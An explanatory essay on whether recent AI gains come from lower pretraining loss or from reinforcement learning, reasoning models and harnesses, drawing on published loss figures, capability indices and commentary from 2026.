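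In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his newsletter, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Memorisation is a possible explanation for good results on almost every benchmark, but if the report is right, it can't explain this result, because the training data contained no proof to memorise.

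None of these tests resembles ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an article on the writer Ramez Naam's website, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them. It uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of task that models complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Naam still calls the models' abilities impressive, but he objects to projecting benchmark trends onto messier work. His objection matters for general reasoning because such reasoning has to include problems that nobody has prepared for automatic scoring.

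### Rising scores with a flat loss

Benchmark scores measure finished systems, so they can't show whether the underlying base models were improving. Better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures these losses on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Code is more predictable than general text, so the losses aren't comparable with Hoffmann's.

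GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki attributes new abilities largely to lower loss, but adds that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that little changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely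 from training after the base stage and from the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, made the same point with figures for individual models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to a proposal by Pachocki that developers agree on limits based partly on this loss. Kaplan objected that the loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

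| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in the loss. OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning, so next-token prediction on ordinary text can't be the main source of that gain. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their losses were nearly identical.

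But the table also contains evidence of gains from pretraining. GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model in the style of o1, but its loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and it scored 10 points higher. OpenAI may also have improved the later training, but the comparison suggests that better prediction still improved performance at a time when many people thought pretraining had stopped producing gains.

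The flat stretch in OpenAI's losses could be partly a measurement artefact, as Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions one possible cause. GPT-4o introduced a new vocabulary, and OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change. Suppose a file takes up 1,000 tokens in the old vocabulary and a model's loss is 0.90 nats per token, or 900 nats in total. If the same file takes up only 950 tokens in the new vocabulary, an equally good model has a loss of 0.947 nats per token. That apparent increase is larger than the total improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is safer, because the change came before all three.

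### What happened in 2026?

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI systems doing the research. gw (2026) gives a more specific explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Several larger training runs in quick succession would then produce a sudden drop that can't continue at the same speed. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations should have to be more convincing.

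In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining kept improving while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. He would still like to see the losses plotted against the amount of computation. That would help, because a graph against time can't show whether the gains came from better methods or more computation. Raschka also mentions the share of code in the training data as a likely source of gains. Since OpenAI measures its loss on code, a model trained on more code would score better even if it had learned nothing new about other subjects.

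Although the loss fell seven times faster, Epoch AI's index of ability rose at close to its earlier rate. It gained 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, compared with the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since 2024. The index may be a poor measure of this, since nobody knows whether a point near the top represents the same amount of ability as a point lower down. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, to be more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways.

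Anthropic's models also began improving faster, though the cause is disputed. A METR report described in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) found that they improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in previous years. METR's researchers estimate that increased use of AI in research could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

In a 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposes a simpler cause. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company had one such acceleration, so Anthropic's may mark when it adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. If so, people who treat it as a new kind of progress are counting the same innovation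 twice. The argument rests on the timing of a few noisy data points, but it fits the jump from GPT-4o to o3.

According to Anthropic's latest figures, reported by 机器之心, an unreleased model from November 2026 had both a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

### What gains and slowdowns can prove

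Systems built on next-token prediction have advanced beyond GPT-4, contrary to forecasts that they would stall at that level. They have also produced new mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can only repeat known solutions. But these systems combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and, in many cases, tools. A proof checker like Lean, for instance, lets a system discard its failed attempts, so a proof that passes is weak evidence of how often the model reasons correctly without the checker.

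ARC-AGI-3 provides an unusually clear measurement of how much a score can depend on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The higher score is the one that matters to someone who wants the games solved, but neither score shows what next-token prediction alone taught the model, because it had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

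A slowdown would be just as ambiguous. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's base loss had hardly moved in almost three years, but a few months later it was falling quickly. Unless the newer models depend on a different architecture, which outsiders can't check, the flat period wasn't caused by a limit of the Transformer. It could have been caused by failed training runs, a decision to use computing power for reinforcement learning, or a change in how OpenAI counted tokens. A shortage of good text would also slow the decline in loss, but it wouldn't show a limit of the architecture, because a different network would face the same shortage.

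Ability could still be improving even if the loss had almost stopped falling. As Pachocki notes, nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's test code, which is the lowest loss any model could reach, and progress on the loss must slow as models approach it. If the entropy is 0.6 nats, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half. The last of the avoidable loss would come from whatever is hardest to predict, which could include much of the reasoning.

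Researchers would need two kinds of comparison to separate the contributions. One would give the same base model different later training, as OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to doing with their successive releases. The other would give base models with clearly different losses the same reinforcement learning and tools, and test them on new problems before and after the reinforcement learning. If the model with the lower loss then solved longer and less familiar problems, better prediction would explain the difference.
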